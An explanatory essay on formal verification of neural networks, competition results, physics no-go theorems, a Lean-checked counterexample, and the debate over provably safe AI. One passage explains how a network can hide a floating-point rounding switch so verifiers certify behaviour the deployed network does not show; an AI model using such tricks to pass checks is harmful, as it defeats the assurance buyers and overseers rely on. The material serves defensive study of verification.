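Suppose the network answers "yes" when f is positive. For a = 1 and b = 0, f is 2 − 1 = 1. Let each input change by up to 0.1, so a lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and b between −0.1 and 0.1. Interval arithmetic follows these ranges through the formula. The first part, 2a − b, lies between 1.7 and 2.3, and the second, a + b, between 0.8 and 1.2. Therefore f lies between 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5 and 2.3 − 0.8 = 1.5, and because it stays positive, the claim is proved for all of the infinitely many changes.

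| Largest change to each input | Range from interval arithmetic | True range of f | Claim that f stays positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.7 to 1.3 | Proved |
| 0.3 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0.1 to 1.9 | True, but undecided by this method |
| 0.4 | −1.0 to 3.0 | −0.2 to 2.2 | False |

For changes of up to 0.3, the method is inconclusive. It gets −0.5 by combining the smallest value of the first part, where a is 0.7, with the largest value of the second, where a is 1.3, even though a can't have both values at once. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, warns that overestimates like this can lead to silly failures, although the approach works well in practice.

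One remedy is to cut the range of a into eight equal strips and repeat the calculation for each. This shows that f is at least 0.025 in every strip, so the claim holds. Another remedy is to keep track of the formula instead of only its range. Both parts stay positive here, so f is a − 2b, which is at least 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. No method can prove the claim for changes of up to 0.4, because the witness a = 0.6, b = 0.4 refutes it by giving f = −0.2.

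The best verifiers combine both remedies. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for thirteen verifiers on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to another 1,182, together 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, which its developers made in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, came a close second.

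The size of network that can be verified depends heavily on the type of network and the claim. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 claims about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of these claims allowed only a single pixel to change. The competition's vision transformers, which have the same basic design as language models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, about a millionth as many as a language model with 70 billion. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 claims about these transformers within its limit of 100 seconds per claim. These claims allowed each colour value of an image to change by one step out of 255.

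Verification is NP-complete for common kinds of network, so some small problems can take extremely long to solve. The competition included 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and the best tools solved all of them. But α,β-CROWN failed to decide 5% of 60,000 claims about six networks trained specifically for robustness, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each claim. A timeout leaves the claim open and isn't evidence of a counterexample.

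A verifier can also be wrong. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 claims about transformers. This could be a real advance or a bug, and the competition was unlikely to reveal which, because its rules accept "proved" unless another tool produces a counterexample, and the benchmark's makers had already removed nearly all the images for which they could find one. They warn that the benchmark may not expose faulty verifiers. As a remedy, Ladner and colleagues suggest the long-term goal of requiring tools to supply a certificate with every "proved", as SAT solvers already do.

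Some claims cover much more than the neighbourhood of one input. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each claim covers ranges of the five numbers that describe an encounter. Some originally took days to check, and a few checks never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 claims within about two minutes each.

The owner of a secret network can combine the two kinds of proof by showing in zero knowledge that a verifier's calculation gave a certain bound. For a network with three layers of 20 neurons, *Certified but Private* (2026) reports a proving time of 45 seconds, compared with about a hundredth of a second for the ordinary calculation.

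### Real numbers and rounded ones

Nearly all these proofs treat the network as a formula in real numbers, but the network people use rounds its calculations. In the small example, f is at least 0.1 and rounding errors are around a millionth of that, so the conclusion still holds. Szász and colleagues show that a conclusion proved for real numbers does not always hold once the calculations are rounded.

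An attacker can mislead a verifier by exploiting floating-point rounding, which also makes runs hard to reproduce. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, whereas exact or 64-bit arithmetic gives 1. The attacker can build such a sum into a network as a switch, so that the network behaves normally when the sum is 1 and swaps its answers when it is 0. A proof about the real-number formula covers only the first case. Using networks that detect the precision or order of the additions, Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network doesn't run in exact arithmetic. Verification has to account for the hardware and software that will run the network, and for every order of addition if the order can vary.

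Most developers aren't trying to fool a verifier, so this result doesn't show how often ordinary networks break their guarantees. It matters most when a buyer relies on a certificate for a network that somebody else built. One way to avoid the problem is to use fixed-point numbers, which are whole numbers with an agreed scale. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order if none grows too large for its storage. Fixed-point numbers would also make the network reproducible and easier to handle in zero-knowledge proofs.

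Rounding complicates counterexamples too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a tiny amount, so one tool could correctly prove a claim while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026 the organisers have required a counterexample's input to satisfy its limits exactly. A tool still gets its points if the output misses its condition by up to 0.0001, but the organisers no longer treat such a counterexample as evidence against another tool's proof.

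### Why "this training method does not help" has no formal version

These methods prove claims about one network that has already been trained. The claim that starting training with easy examples doesn't help is about how networks will perform on new data after training, and researchers haven't agreed on how to state it formally.

For some simple models, it can be proved that the order of the training examples doesn't improve the final result. Linear regression predicts with a weighted sum of the inputs and chooses the weights that give the smallest total squared error on the training data. If no input is a combination of the others, only one choice of weights achieves that minimum. Every training procedure that reaches the minimum therefore produces the same predictions, whether the easy examples came first or last. A deep network's error has many low points, and the order of the examples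 can affect where training ends up.

Defining "does not help" as an average over all possible data doesn't tell us whether a training method helps on real photographs, because their labels are far from random. Suppose two new images each need the label "yes" or "no". There are four ways to label them, and averaged over these four, any pair of predictions gets exactly one right. For any number of images, any set of predictions gets half right on average, so no training method is better than any other under this definition. David Wolpert published theorems of this kind in 1996.

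A useful theorem would need a description of realistic data and a way to predict how a trained network performs on them. The standard theory gives only very loose limits. If a training method can choose among N networks and sees m random examples, then with probability 1 − δ the error rates on old and new data differ by at most

√(ln(2N/δ)/(2m)).

A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2^32,000,000 possible settings. With 50,000 examples, the formula gives about 14.9, which means the two error rates differ by at most 1,490 percentage points. This bound is uninformative because two error rates can never differ by more than 100 points.

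In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and four colleagues showed why better counting of possible networks isn't enough to give a useful limit on a network's errors. They trained standard image classifiers on 50,000 pictures with random labels, and the classifiers learned every label. On new pictures with random labels, no classifier can beat guessing. A limit based only on the network's design and training error must also hold for random labels, so it can't show that the same network does well on real ones. Later that year, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a limit of about 16% on the error rate of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. This was a real improvement, but the actual error rate was about 3%, so the limit was still too loose to settle the half-point differences that experimenters often argue about.

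Researchers predict the results of large training runs by fitting curves, called scaling laws, to the results of small ones. These predictions can be accurate, but the curves summarise past measurements and can't rule out that an untested variant of a method would work.

### Physical theorems and their assumptions

A theorem in physics describes a mathematical model, and it applies to nature only if nature satisfies its assumptions. Physicists call a theorem that rules something out a no-go theorem. In two famous cases, the derivation was correct but many people drew too broad a conclusion from it.

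Quantum mechanics usually predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. A hidden-variable theory adds information that fixes each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann published a proof that no such theory is possible. The proof assumes that if one quantity is the sum of two others, its average is the sum of their averages, even in a state where hidden variables fix all the values.

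Electron spin shows how this leads to a contradiction. In suitable units, measuring spin along any direction gives 1 or −1. According to the quantum formulas, the sum of the spins along two perpendicular directions is √2 times the spin along the diagonal between them. If all the values are fixed, the sum is −2, 0 or 2. But √2 times the diagonal spin is about 1.41 or −1.41, so no state can have fixed values for all three spins.

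Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that von Neumann had no reason to apply this rule to fixed values, but few physicists noticed. Quantum mechanics requires the rule for averages over many electrons, but nothing requires it for individual electrons. The spin along both perpendicular directions can't be measured at once, and measuring the diagonal spin takes a third experiment with the magnet turned. In 1952 David Bohm published a working hidden-variable theory that makes the same predictions as ordinary quantum mechanics, which is a counterexample to the broad claim. John Bell independently made the same objection as Hermann in 1966.

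Scholars still dispute what von Neumann meant. Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that von Neumann was trying to rule out only theories that keep the quantum relations between quantities, which the theorem does rule out. David Mermin and Rüdiger Schack replied in 2018 that von Neumann had overlooked the weakness of the assumption. On either reading, people who cited the theorem against all hidden-variable theories were wrong.

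Bell had meanwhile found a theorem with a more defensible assumption. In its usual modern form, two distant laboratories each choose between two measurements, with results A or A′ in one and B or B′ in the other, all equal to 1 or −1. Suppose shared hidden information fixes the results, and neither laboratory's choice affects the other's result. Then AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ is always 2 or −2, as checking all 16 cases confirms, so its average can't exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows averages up to about 2.83, and experiments have found averages above 2. These experiments rule out the class of theories that meet these conditions, as long as the hidden information doesn't influence which measurements the laboratories choose. They don't rule out Bohm's theory, in which distant events affect each other.

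The second case concerns the symmetries of physics. Some, such as rotations, act on space and time. Others, called internal symmetries, exchange kinds of particle. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under certain assumptions, a larger symmetry can combine the two only in a trivial way. Roughly, when two particles collide, the conservation of energy and momentum leaves only the angle of scattering free. A further symmetry tied to space and time would add another conserved quantity and allow only special angles, which would contradict the theorem's assumption that the probability of scattering varies smoothly with the angle.

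Coleman and Mandula also assumed that the symmetries form a Lie algebra, in which one compares two operations by applying them in both orders and subtracting the results, AB − BA. This was the standard mathematical description of a symmetry, and hardly anyone would have thought of it as a restriction. Supersymmetry, which physicists developed in the early 1970s, connects the particles of matter with the particles that carry forces. It lies outside the theorem because it also contains operations for which one adds the two results, AB + BA. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius worked out which symmetries are possible under the wider definition. Avoiding a no-go theorem shows only that an idea is possible, and experiments haven't found the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts.

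### A false theorem that Lean exposed

A proof checker would have accepted both theorems, because the steps follow from the assumptions. But it can find mistakes in the steps. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes such a mistake in a standard reference from 2006. The two Higgs doublet model is a popular extension of the standard theory of particles. It is stable if its potential energy never falls below some fixed value. The 2006 paper presented a condition as both necessary and sufficient for stability.

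The energy depends on an overall size K, which is positive, and a direction k, a vector of length at most 1:

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k).

The condition was that in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ isn't negative. The energy then has a lowest value along each direction. But stability requires a single lower bound for all directions, and the lowest values may get arbitrarily low as the direction changes.

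Tooby-Smith gives an example that satisfies the condition, with J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)², where k₁ and k₂ are the first two components of k. In a direction 0.1 radians from the first axis, the minimum energy is about −100. At 0.01 radians it is about −10,000, and it falls without limit as the angle shrinks. The potential is therefore unstable, and Lean has checked the counterexample. The mistake amounts to confusing "there is one floor for all directions" with "there is a floor for each direction", which is easy to do in prose, whereas Lean requires an author to write the two differently.

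The error probably matters little in practice, because it affects only borderline potentials and many physicists use just the K² part of the energy when they study stability. It worries Tooby-Smith because this was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalise, and Tooby-Smith had picked it because it looked easy and likely to be correct. One case doesn't give an error rate, but it is a reason to check more papers. Checking papers in Lean cannot show whether nature has a second Higgs doublet.

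### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of negative claims about the physical effects of AI, such as "this system will never cause a blackout". In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and others proposed a framework for this called "guaranteed safe AI". In this framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model. In 2023, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had gone further, arguing that provable safety is the only path to controllable AI at or above human level.

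Andrew Dickson objected in a 2024 essay that such proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the most serious threats well enough for a proof to mean much. To prove that a DNA-synthesis machine can't make anything harmful, for example, one would need to know what its products do in a human body. Dickson also doubted that AI would improve such models soon enough to matter. AI has since made proofs much easier to produce, as the 11-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows, but that doesn't make the models they rely on any more accurate.

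Proponents agree that the guarantee is relative to the model, but reply that the model can be cautious instead of exact. For example, a warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second has to stop before it hits anyone. If its brakes slow it by at least 1 metre per second every second, it stops within 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres. The proof requires only a lower limit on the strength of the brakes, much as interval arithmetic requires only the range of each input. Engineers have long built bridges with similar safety margins.

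Critics answer that someone still has to guarantee the limit. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the robot only half as quickly, and it would need 4 metres to stop. Proponents would add a sensor that detects a slippery floor and slows the robot down. This helps, but the sensor can fail in its own ways, and the proof now depends on a model of those failures too.

Proofs about software normally assume that a memory cell keeps its value until the program changes it. In 2014 researchers showed that repeatedly reading one row of a common type of memory chip could flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect now called Rowhammer. The assumption was therefore false for those chips, although the steps in the proofs were valid.

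Critics also object that current language models are too large to verify, since verifiers can prove useful properties only of far smaller networks. Proponents reasonably reply that a verifier can check a system's output without analyzing its internals, just as Lean's kernel checks a proof regardless of which model wrote it. An AI system could submit a control program with a proof that the program is safe, and a small checker would block any program without a valid proof.

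*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes one person's use of this approach over five weeks. AI agents designed a small processor and its software, and Hickey submitted the design for manufacture. Lean's kernel checked the step from the specification to some parts of the circuit, and SAT solvers checked that later versions of the circuit matched earlier ones. In the first submitted design, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage cells came from the parts that Lean had checked, and the agents had written the rest as ordinary hardware code. Hickey's rules require the author to name every unproved assumption, and they leave semiconductor physics to another discipline.

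Critics also say that nobody can write a formal specification of "harm". Proponents answer that a specification can cover a few specific disasters without capturing everything people value. This answer works for a power grid, where engineers can define a blackout in terms of voltages and have good equations for the network. It is much less convincing for an AI system that talks to people, because no equations predict what a person will do after reading a message.

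A more cautious model is easier to defend, but it makes safety harder to prove. If the warehouse's model allows for brakes ten times weaker than normal, the stopping distance becomes 20 metres and the robot can't go near anyone unless it moves very slowly. Splitting the range was enough to prove a previously undecided claim about the small neural network, but the warehouse would have to measure its floors and brakes more precisely, and keep measuring them as they wear.
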